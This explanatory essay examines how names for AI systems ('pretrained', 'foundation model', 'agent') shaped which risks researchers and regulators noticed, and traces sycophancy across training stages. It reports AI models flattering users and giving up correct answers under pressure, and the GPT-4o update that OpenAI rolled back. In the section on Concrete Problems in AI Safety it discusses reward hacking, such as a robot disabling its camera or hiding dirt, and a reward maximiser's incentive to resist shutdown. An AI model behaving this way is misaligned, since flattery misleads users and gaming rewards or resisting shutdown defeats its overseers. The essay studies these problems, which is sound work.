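# How the names given to AI systems shaped which risks researchers and regulators noticed

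## How a name can direct attention to a risk

In 2021 a group at Stanford University was choosing a name for large AI models, such as GPT-3, that other people were adapting to many tasks. The group rejected "pretrained model" because, as Bommasani and Liang explained in *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), the phrase suggested that everything of interest happened after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of a model's training.

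"Foundation model" is one of several names now in use for much the same systems. European legislators wrote "general-purpose AI model" into their AI Act. People worried about dangerous capabilities talk about "frontier models", meaning the most capable models at the time. "Agent" is an older word that now mostly means a system that pursues a goal by taking actions over several steps. A single product can involve all of these. The names suggest different things about what the system is and where its behaviour comes from. If researchers and regulators look for danger where the name suggests it lies, then the choice of name affects which risks they notice, but it is uncertain whether they do. People also pick names to fit what already worries them, in which case the name is a result of their concern.

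### How developers make an assistant

A chatbot such as ChatGPT starts as a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The result is a base model, which will continue any text but doesn't reliably answer questions, since a page with a question on it may well continue with another question.

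Commenters in a LessWrong discussion, *When and why did training become pretraining*, traced the word "pretraining" to language papers from 2018. The goal in those papers was some later task, such as sorting texts into categories, so calling the first run "training" would have implied training on that task. The word remained in use after this reason for it had faded.

Midtraining follows pretraining. Developers continue training the model on the same kind of prediction, using documents they have selected, usually to strengthen specific abilities. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long texts. Midtraining typically takes less data than pretraining and more than the training that follows. The stage got its name late, and the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, according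 to *OctoThinker* (2025). It still had no standard definition when *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gave a working one.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. Engineers first fine-tune the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make highly rated responses more likely. Many developers also use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of responses that a person or another model has ranked.

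*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters plus the architecture needed to compute with them. A system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. In a typical chatbot, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation) is outside the model, and so is any database the system searches for facts. A small trained adapter attached to the model is part of it. Input and output filters may be inside or outside the model, depending on whether they contain trained parameters.

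### Where flattery could come from

Researchers use the name "sycophancy" for one unwanted behaviour, telling users what they want to hear. The usual explanation is that people like agreement and rate agreeable answers highly, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree. This explanation traces the behaviour to preference training.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, also checked the earlier stages of training. They ran three tests of flattery on saved copies of three small open models, whose developers had published a copy from each stage. One test measures how often a model sides with an opinion the user has just stated, with 50% meaning no tendency either way. The base models already scored about 72%. In one of the three models, SmolLM3, midtraining accounted for most of the rise in agreement with opinions, but it also lowered the rate at which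 the model dropped a correct answer under argument from 65.9% to 24.5%. Fine-tuning on example responses then raised that rate to 53.4%.

In all nine pairings of model and test, the checkpoints fine-tuned on examples scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

This does not rule out post-training as a cause. Fine-tuning on examples is part of post-training, and by the end of it scores on the test of social flattery (reassurance, vagueness, going along with the user's framing) had risen from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84%. More capable models that had gone through preference training wrote a good share of the examples, so Yang and colleagues could not exclude the possibility that human preferences had entered indirectly through those examples.

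Some of the confusion comes from the word "sycophancy". Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families and concluded that the word covers two behaviours with different origins. To measure deference, they put a line such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question that the model could answer correctly. They mea­sured the gap log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer), which is large when the model holds its answer firmly. The push is the amount by which the added line reduces this gap, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. In every base model, a professor's claim already produced a larger push than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of this effect is priming, since merely mentioning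 option B produced between half and all of the professor's effect. Post-training multiplied the original gap by roughly two to twenty, so finished models switched less often even though the push was no smaller.

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while the post-trained models gave theirs up more often than their bases did, however firmly they had held them. Yang and colleagues found that base models dropped correct answers 59–78% of the time, but their simulated user argued back with reasons and citations, whereas a bare objection contains no evidence. A base model that treats whatever text is in front of it as evidence could plausibly keep its answer after a bare objection and drop it when given reasons and citations.

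Reward signals can also lead a model to flatter users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

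Human ratings in general seem to be a weaker cause of unwarranted agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public sets of human preferences. The winning answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often in cases where agreement was right. They also trained a small model against an AI judge that graded it on values such as supportiveness, which they had chosen for their likely effect. Unwarranted agreement was 2.95 points higher than under judges that played down the same values.

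Their largest effect required no training and came from placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question. This raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 finished models, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Memory features seem to have a similar effect. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports more flattery from models with a memory system than from models that reread the chat history. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found no such increase from user context in GPT 5.1. OpenAI's first remedy in 2025 was also a change to the text given to the model. It changed the system prompt on the Sunday night and started rolling back the model on the Monday.

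### What a name does

An engineer who wants a model to flatter users less has at least five places to look: pretraining, midtraining, the example responses, the rewards and preferences, and the system around the model. A name can make some of these easier to think of than others, because it implies where the behaviour comes from. Yang and colleagues point out that blaming preferences shifts responsibility towards the users who hold them, while blaming the choice of training data leaves it with the developer. Sun and colleagues describe how a Shanghai court had to make a similar choice about responsibility in September 2025. The two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's model, argued that the model could already produce explicit text. The court looked at what they had added, including their changes to the system prompt, and convicted them of producing obscene material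 for profit.

A name also defines what people study. The Stanford group rejected "large language model" because it wanted to include models of images, proteins and much else, and anyone who uses the narrower term will test a narrower range of models. Similarly, OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onward, as its products grew to include more than the model itself.

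A name can also draw attention to a risk by analogy. A builder lays a foundation first, it is useless until someone builds on it, and everything above suffers if it is shaky. Bommasani and Liang wanted the word "foundation" to convey all of this, including the possible shakiness. Other comparisons are chosen less deliberately. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft and colleagues, 2019) found that 57% of the definitions in policy documents stressed a comparison with human thought or behaviour, whereas AI researchers leaned towards technical function. Of the 40 documents, 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it. Matthijs Maas, a legal researcher who reviewed such comparisons in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, argues that they shape a technology from its development to its regulation. His examples, as summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter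 in AI Law and Policy*, include AI as a "critical strategic asset" and AI as an "agent". Neither is strictly wrong, but they make different features of the technology look like the ones to regulate.

A name can determine what a law covers, because the law's duties apply only to systems that fit its definition. In many countries, courts read a term by its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists meant.

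These uses conflict because people define AI for different reasons. Maas separates three purposes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* (2023). People who want to build AI define it by its techniques and goals. People who want to study its effects define it from the outside, together with the developers and maintainers around it. Regulators need a definition that an official can apply to a case. His review collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, based variously on the form of the technology, the expected path to it, its effects on society or its dangerous capabilities. With so many in circulation, definitions are easily used for purposes they weren't written for. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, states that its definition of an AI system deliberately leaves liability aside, but the EU's AI Act, whose purpose is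 to impose obligations, uses much the same wording.

### When a legal term drifts from its goal

Maas calls the resulting danger governance misspecification. A legislator who can't write a desired outcome directly into law writes in a stand-in that officials can check. The law works as long as the stand-in tracks the outcome, but fails if the legislator misunderstood the technology from the start or if the technology later changes.

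His clearest case is American export control in the 1990s. To keep computing power from adversaries, the government restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the initial threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). If speed doubles every two years, a rough reading of Moore's law, computers become 32 times faster in a decade, so the ordinary successors of a machine rated at just over 6 MTOPS would reach the threshold within ten years. A fixed threshold therefore comes to cover a different class of machine. The government had to update it six times within a decade, and the controls still became less able to stop adversaries from getting the computing they needed. They may even have harmed national security by holding back American manufacturers.

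A badly chosen number is at least easy to change. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. Engineers had found a way around the term, even though the technology hadn't outgrown it.

### Telling influence from coincidence

A name's effect on the scope of a law is easy to check, because the law's definition states what it covers. Claims that a name directed attention to a risk are easy to make but much harder to support. Three questions can help test them.

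If interest in a risk was already rising when a name caught on, the name didn't start it. Language researchers had adopted BERT, a pretrained model, almost everywhere before anyone used the term "foundation model", so the term can at most have redirected attention that such models already had.

A binding EU law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk both drew on the OECD's definition of an AI system. The shared wording therefore can't explain why only the EU law imposes duties.

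Cost, access, products, funding or events may explain the change as well as the name does. An experiment can hold these fixed and vary only the wording, but a historical comparison can't. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy, under that name, for some time before April 2025, yet the company's release process had no test for it. OpenAI set about adding one after the rollback, when the name was already familiar but the public failure was new. Access matters as much. Yang and colleagues could follow flattery through the stages of training only because a few developers had published their checkpoints and training recipes. Researchers with only a finished model might well have concentrated on the last stages, whatever anyone called them.

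## From agents to foundation models, up to 2021

Before large language models, people who wrote about the risks of advanced AI usually had an agent in mind. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, long the standard introduction to the field, defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, which includes even a thermostat. Russell and Norvig were mainly interested in rational agents, which choose the action they expect to score best on a performance measure, given what they have perceived and what they already know.

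Reinforcement learning gives this idea a mathematical form. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It has to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are successive rewards and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Someone who knows the reward and the environment can in principle work out how well a perfect learner will eventually perform, and roughly how it will behave, without knowing how it learned. Training history matters only to the extent that the learner falls short of perfection. So when an agent of this kind misbehaves, it is natural to suspect the objective. In Russell and Norvig's example, a vacuum-cleaning agent that scores points for the dirt it collects can score very well by dumping the dirt back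 onto the floor and collecting it again.

### Five problems from one picture

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) turned this picture into a research agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They focused on accidents, in which a designer had an objective in mind but the finished system did something harmful and unexpected. They asked where in the process things could go wrong and illustrated the answers with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

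The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the objective doesn't mention the vase (a negative side effect). A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its camera (reward hacking). The designer may also have the right objective but be unable to check it often. Nobody will spend hours inspecting the office after every cleaning, so the robot trains on a simpler signal, such as whether any dirt is visible, and can earn reward by hiding the dirt. Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of scalable oversight. Even with a perfect objective, learning can go wrong. The robot might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or it might use behavior it learned in the office on a factory floor, where that behavior is dangerous (distributional shift).

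The proposed remedies for side effects mostly changed the objective again. One could penalize the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present and initial states, but the robot would then also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, although "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

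Another idea was to penalise an agent's influence, measured as empowerment. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the agent's possible actions and its future state, or roughly how precisely the agent can steer what happens next. This measure can understate how much an action affects the world. A button that cuts the power to a million houses gives the agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent has just two options, pressing it or leaving it alone.

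Resistance to shutdown also follows from the formula. A machine that is off collects no more reward, so an agent that maximises reward has a reason to stop people from turning it off. Amodei and colleagues mention the problem only briefly, when discussing work on agents that cooperate with a human to achieve the human's goals. Researchers studying a spam filter would have been unlikely to discover this problem, because a spam filter has no future rewards to lose.

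The worry seems to predate this vocabulary of practical problems. Public discussion in 2016 already centred on misspecified objectives in superintelligent agents, and Amodei and colleagues wanted to restate the worry in terms that machine learning researchers could run experiments on. They also had technical reasons to concentrate on agents, since computers had recently made rapid progress at video games and Go, reinforcement learning looked increasingly promising, and systems were gaining autonomy. Because much of the most exciting technology of the day could be accurately described as agents, it is difficult to say how much the word itself contributed to the focus on these risks.

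### Tools and agents

Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which only output recommendations have relatively limited potential for harm. People had been arguing about this since 2012, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied the risks of superintelligent AI. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of system, which he called tool AI.

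The post *Tools versus agents* reproduces Karnofsky's definitions of tool AI and agent AI. A tool AI calculates which action would maximise some parameter, based on an existing data set. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely results and which other actions would score well. An agent AI makes the same calculation and then executes the action. Karnofsky observed that most software already works as a tool or could easily do so. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its best candidate answers with a score next to each.

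The same post illustrates the appeal with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans: kill everybody or cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the wrong plan, whereas with a tool, a person reads both and picks the cure. This works if the person can tell the plans apart, but it works much less well if the AI returns ten thousand plans or if its user-friendly summary leaves out a harmful step.

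In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, renamed Karnofsky's tool a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", an Oracle being an AI that only answers questions. The two names suggest different risks. People think of a tool as idle until somebody uses it, but a planning Oracle has to search through possible futures and choose what to tell people about them, so it already has much of what makes an agent alarming before it takes any action.

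Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in 2016 that AI tools would become agents even if tools were safer. An agent is quicker and cheaper than a tool that waits for a person to approve each step, so companies will prefer agents. Agents should also become more capable, because a system that can choose actions can choose which data to learn from and how long to spend on a problem. After GPT-3, Gwern put more weight on the argument that agency seems to emerge by default in sufficiently capable systems and is hard to prevent.

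In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised how studies of superintelligence typically cast AI as the mind of a rational agent with a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing range of services, each of which does a bounded task, such as developing new services. On this view, society could have superintelligent performance at any task it liked without building a single superintelligent agent.

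Gwern and Drexler disagree mainly about whether people would leave AI services as they are or turn them into agents. Developers have since turned text predictors into agents and sold them widely, which is closer to what Gwern expected. But the older theory of agents may not describe these products well, since they did not start out as reward maximisers.

### What the agent picture left faint

Both of Karnofsky's definitions begin from an "existing data set D". The argument was about what the system does next and hardly depended on where D came from.

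In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues list insufficient or poorly curated training data among the causes of accidents, and they mention that a language model could confidently output offensive text. But they treat the data chiefly as a distribution, p₀, which may differ from the distribution p* that the system encounters in use. On this account, offensive text is an error caused by unfamiliar input. That doesn't describe a model that picks up slurs from its training text and repeats them to users who write much like the people in that text, because p₀ matches p* and the fault is in p₀ itself.

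Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out misuse. Their 2016 paper dealt with accidents, meaning harm that the designer did not intend, so it did not cover a criminal who builds a system to break into websites. They had noticed such risks, because near the end of the paper they list abuse, fairness, privacy and security as related problems and call research on them urgent and promising. They also remarked that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean accidents. By 2022 others had broadened the term. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the 2016 list with a survey by Hendrycks and colleagues that widened "safety" to include monitoring and systemic effects, such as cybersecurity threats that AI makes worse.

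*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) applied the 2016 vocabulary to real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and the National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the company's inadequate safety culture. Safety researchers' term for such situations, "absent supervision", suggests instead that nobody had planned for an operator who wasn't watching.

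A fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 followed a similar pattern. The car had what researchers call safe interruptibility, since the driver could have overridden it, but he had come to rely on the automation and did nothing.

Raji and Dobbe's medical example is about data. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in a version of Watson meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so Watson's advice came from official guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 a new drug won approval on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and the guidelines for lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe also count harms that occur before a system makes any decision, such as the collection of millions of faces for facial recognition and the poor pay of the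 people who label data.

Raji and Dobbe selected these few cases themselves, and Amodei and colleagues never offered the cleaning robot as a model of a company's management. The driving cases are still a fair test, because the vocabulary had terms that seemed to fit both crashes. In each case, the term suggested a missing safety feature, but investigators found that the feature existed and people had not used it.

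### What "pre" meant in 2018

During this argument about agents, language researchers made fast progress with systems that learned from text and had no reward to maximise. They called the main part of the learning "pretraining".

The word "pretraining" is older than the 2018 language papers that made it familiar. In 2006 it described a way of training a deep network one layer at a time on unlabelled data, such as images, so that later training with labels could start from good weights. Even then, most of the information in the weights came from the images, and the labels adjusted the weights only slightly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues ran extensive simulations for *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), and their results suggested that pretraining guides the later learning towards solutions that generalise better. Pretraining was still a preparation for the later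 learning, which was the goal.

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, made the method work well for sorting texts into categories. They trained a language model on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words, and then on text from the target task, such as film reviews. Finally, they added a classifier and trained it to label each review as positive or negative. With 100 labelled reviews, the resulting model matched one trained from scratch on 1,000. When they also trained the language model on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on 10,000.

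Pretraining took the most computation, but it only had to be done once. Howard and Ruder called fine-tuning the classifier "the most critical part", because being too aggressive erased what the model had learned from Wikipedia, while being too cautious made learning slow.

OpenAI's first GPT followed the same plan with a transformer, the type of network behind most later language models. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first pretrained the network to predict each word or word fragment from the k before it, maximising Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁) over more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it to predict the correct label y for an input x, maximising Σ log P(y | x). They described the purpose of pretraining as finding "a good initialization point".

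A few months later, in *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained a network to predict 15% of the word pieces in a text, most of them hidden, from the context on both sides. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of this pretrained network for each task and set records on eleven tasks. Starting from the pretrained network, anyone could reproduce each result in an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors.

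Under this practice the "pre" was accurate, since nobody needed a machine that fills in missing words.

In 2020, GPT-3 weakened the reason for the name "pretraining". It could make a passable attempt at many tasks from a description in the prompt, without any fine-tuning. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) observed in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that GPT-3's developers had neither specifically trained it for this ability nor anticipated it. Users were now prompting the pretrained model directly, with no later training for the "pre" to refer to. But by then the word was part of the name GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer"), and the field was used to it. When developers later began to post-train assistants, pretraining was again followed by another stage of training.

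The prefix in "pretraining" clearly didn't lead the researchers of 2018 to neglect that first stage in their methods. Nearly everything that Devlin and colleagues presented as new was in pretraining, and they called fine-tuning straightforward.

Howard and Ruder left pretraining on more diverse corpora to future work. Both Radford and colleagues and Devlin and colleagues wanted long unbroken passages, which help a network learn from context, and Devlin and colleagues discarded Wikipedia's lists, tables and headers. These choices all concerned performance. That is to be expected in papers whose readers would compare benchmark scores, so the "pre" in "pretraining" may have had little influence on them.

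### How Stanford chose "foundation model"

In a Stanford report of August 2021, Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues defined a foundation model as any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks, generally by fine-tuning or a similar method. They added that the training usually relies on self-supervision at scale, where the training task, such as predicting a missing word, is derived automatically from unlabelled data. They acknowledged that none of this technology was new, but they wanted a name for the change in practice, in which a single model had become the starting point for many systems.

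The group first considered the terms already in use. Bommasani and Liang recall rejecting "large language model" as too narrow, "pretrained model" as having the wrong emphasis, and "self-supervised model" as too specific to one training objective. They also felt that most existing terms failed to convey how carefully developers ought to build such models.

So they considered new names. Several referred to the model's many uses: "universal model", "generalist model", "multi-purpose model", "task-agnostic model" and "polymodel". Others described it as a base for something else, such as "platform model", "inframodel", "base model" and "broadbase model". "Pluripotent model" came from the biologists' word for stem cells that can turn into many kinds of tissue. The debate took several weeks and included a tournament between the candidate names in which everyone in the research centre had a say.

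Bommasani and colleagues explained why they rejected a few of the alternatives to "foundation model". They wrote that "general-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model" captured the range of uses, but not that the model was unfinished and needed to be adapted. "Task-agnostic model" described how the model was trained, but not what that meant for its applications. Two of the rejected terms came into use anyway. Researchers now routinely use "base model", and European legislators adopted "general-purpose AI model".

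The group chose "foundation" because the comparison with a building conveyed both that the model was unfinished and that its quality mattered. They rejected "foundational model" because it would have implied that the models supply the fundamental principles of AI, which Bommasani and Liang said they neither claimed nor believed. The two also pointed out that English speakers talk about shaky foundations but don't call anything "shaky and foundational". Some people at the centre would have preferred a different name.

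Few names come with such a clear record of what the people who chose them wanted others to notice. The record is evidence of their intentions, but it doesn't show whether other people noticed those things.

### What the name stressed

Bommasani and colleagues summed up the significance of foundation models in two words, emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that behaviour arises from training without anyone explicitly building it in. Homogenisation means that many applications come to rely on the same methods and eventually on the same model. By 2021 almost all the best language systems were adapted from a few models, such as BERT, RoBERTa, BART and T5. Google's search engine, which had four billion users, used BERT as one of its signals.

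An improvement to BERT can improve everything built on it, but flaws can spread the same way. If BERT has absorbed a prejudice from its training text, a company that fine-tunes it to screen job applications may get the prejudice too, without having done anything to cause it. There is also a security risk. In their chapter summaries, Bommasani and colleagues call a foundation model a single point of failure and therefore a prime target for attackers. Emergence makes these risks worse, because developers can't fully list the flaws they are passing on.

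The agent picture doesn't draw attention to this risk. The cleaning robot has one designer, one objective and one office, where any failure would occur. Nothing about it suggests that ten thousand other robots might share the fault. The word "foundation" leads people to ask first who else depends on the model. It also directs attention to training data as the source of behaviour. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that this data largely determines what the models can do, and they proposed a data hub to help people select, document and inspect it.

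The report still covers the older concerns in a section on AI safety and alignment, which discusses misspecified goals and values and the need to forecast whether abilities such as deception or strategic planning might emerge. But because a foundation doesn't plan, a reader who took the metaphor literally would probably not look for such abilities first.

The metaphor also puts some distance between the model and its users. Bommasani and colleagues described the models as "intermediary assets" that people should generally not use directly. They admitted that the social impact of a particular system with particular users is easier to reason about than that of a model anyone might adapt for anything. The models really were hard to assess in this way, and the decision to study them as a class brought that difficulty with it.

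### Objections to the name

Some critics disputed that these models deserved to be called foundations. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, both longstanding sceptics about deep learning, argued that the models were too unreliable to build on. Jitendra Malik, who works on computer vision, stressed the importance to AI of perception, physical action and language grounded in the physical world. Bommasani and Liang replied that foundation models need not learn from text alone. CLIP learns from pairs of images and text, and MERLOT from YouTube videos with transcripts. They also said that the name did not endorse the models, since existing ones were shaky in significant ways and the word was meant to invite inspection.

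That answer holds for careful readers but is less convincing for everyone else, because "foundation" sounds respectable in ordinary use and most people who meet a technical term never read why somebody chose it.

One charge against the name "foundation models" was that it could erase the criticism attached to an older name. People had written about the biases and costs of "large language models". If researchers and officials now discussed "foundation models", a newcomer might start with the literature under that name and never find the earlier work. The old term had also just become notorious. On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, tweeted that Google had fired her after a dispute over a paper about large language models. The following week, according to Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models and the Future of AI Ethics* (2021), search traffic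 for the phrase went from zero to 100, presumably on a scale where 100 marks the peak. Eight months later Stanford proposed the term "foundation models" for a class that included large language models.

Bommasani and Liang accepted that the risk was real but did not think it justified calling other kinds of model "large language models". They wanted people who used the new term to apply the older criticism to the models it covered. They also claimed that the new name made the criticism more serious, because a biased model matters more when it is the basis for many others. They didn't intend the term to replace the old ones everywhere. "Pretrained model", for example, would remain the right choice for emphasising adaptation.

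Their reply is sound for their own report, which has sections on inequity, the environment and the ethics of scale. But it doesn't show what happened elsewhere, and the charge is about readers who come across the name without the report. "Large language model" stayed in common use, though, so the kind of newcomer the critics described could still find the older work under its old name.

### Pretraining data under the older names

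*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper in the Google dispute, also provides a test of what the Stanford group said about "pretrained model". Bender, Gebru and colleagues presented it in March 2021, five months before the Stanford report. The paper uses the terms "pretrained models" and "language models", and it mostly examines the first stage of training.

Bender and colleagues began with the emissions and expense of large language models. Earlier researchers had estimated that training one transformer, together with an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They also estimated that a gain of 0.1 points on a standard measure of translation quality could cost an extra $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues added that the people most exposed to climate change were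 among the least likely to benefit from the models. Much of the Maldives may be under water by 2100, for example, but nobody was building comparable models for its language, Dhivehi.

Bender and colleagues then turned to the training text itself. BERT was trained on 16 gigabytes of text, and Switch-C, the largest model in their list by number of parameters, on 745. They argued that even this much text doesn't represent everybody, because it is selected in several steps and dominant views are more likely to survive each one. Younger people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online, only some online discussions end up in a web crawl, and filtering then removes more. They concluded that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in English training text than in the population.

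"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended that developers budget from the start for selecting and documenting data, and collect no more than they can document. Otherwise they end up with what the paper calls documentation debt, where a dataset has grown so large that nobody knows what is in it.

The word "pretrained" did not prevent any of this, so it did not hide the first stage of training from view. Bommasani and Liang did not quite claim that it did. They said only that the word suggested the interesting part came later, which could still be true of the average researcher. Bender and colleagues themselves describe a field that took pretrained models, fine-tuned them and climbed the leaderboards, which is roughly what one would expect if Bommasani and Liang were right.

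One would also expect this if researchers simply got more credit for high scores than for documenting datasets, and some evidence supports that explanation. Bender and colleagues cite a sample of papers from three conferences in 2018 and 2019, in which most claimed better accuracy as their only main contribution and none claimed efficiency. One conference was on computer vision and another covered machine learning in general, so the habit was not confined to researchers working on pretrained language models.

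Bender and colleagues also had a second term available, "language model". They defined a language model by how it learns, as a system trained to predict words or characters from their context, and that definition draws attention to the text it learned from. Perhaps "language model" helped them to see the data and "pretrained" made no difference either way. One paper isn't enough to separate the effects of the two terms, but it does establish that scrutiny of these models came before the term "foundation model". When Bommasani and colleagues introduced that term, they remarked in their opening paragraph that the models had already become "a topic of intense scrutiny", citing *Stochastic Parrots*.

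## Alignment becomes work on post-training, 2020 to 2024

GPT-3, which OpenAI finished in 2020, could attempt many tasks but often did something other than what its user wanted. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI's alignment team gave the example of someone who wants an explanation of the Moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it treated the request as text on a random web page and predicted how the page would continue.

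Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the language-modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from following instructions. Earlier writers had also blamed the objective when discussing reward-driven agents. Rather than change the language-modelling objective, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues took GPT-3 as it was and trained it further. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, observed that earlier work on aligning language models had almost exclusively adjusted models after pretraining.

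### A prompt in front of a finished model

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defined an AI as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. The definition leaves open when a model becomes aligned. But they also explained that they could now study alignment directly because large language models had made highly capable general-purpose AIs available for the first time. Their research therefore started from models that had already been pretrained.

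The researchers' simplest method was a prompt, which required no further training. They wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before the user's question. With this prompt, models of up to 52 billion parameters did better on about 200 test comparisons and produced less toxic text. The larger models benefited more.

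None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. They presumably drew on how polite assistants and similar characters behave in the pretraining text. Askell and colleagues wrote that a model takes on the persona implicit in its prompt.

The researchers still expected prompting to be insufficient, since a model that imitates an honest assistant may imply that it can book a flight when it can't. So they also studied training on human preferences. Such data is expensive, but a preference model needed less of it if they first trained it on public data, such as votes on Stack Exchange and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. They called this extra stage "preference model pre-training". It came after ordinary pretraining, and the "pre" again meant only that another stage would follow.

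### How InstructGPT learned from human feedback

Ouyang and colleagues used a method that came from research on agents. Some of them had helped develop it for simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2020 OpenAI had applied it to summarising text. The method was meant to address the old difficulty of writing down the right objective. People only have to say which of two results they prefer, and a model learns the objective from their choices.

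OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected prompts, mostly from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers from the models. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, each with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂.

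These pairs trained a reward model, a separate network with 6 billion parameters that assigns a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Training minimised the average of −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the reward model in effect predicts a 50% chance that a contractor will prefer the first. If the first scores one point higher, the predicted chance is 73%.

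In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the parameters. It maximised the expected value of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + γ log π(z).

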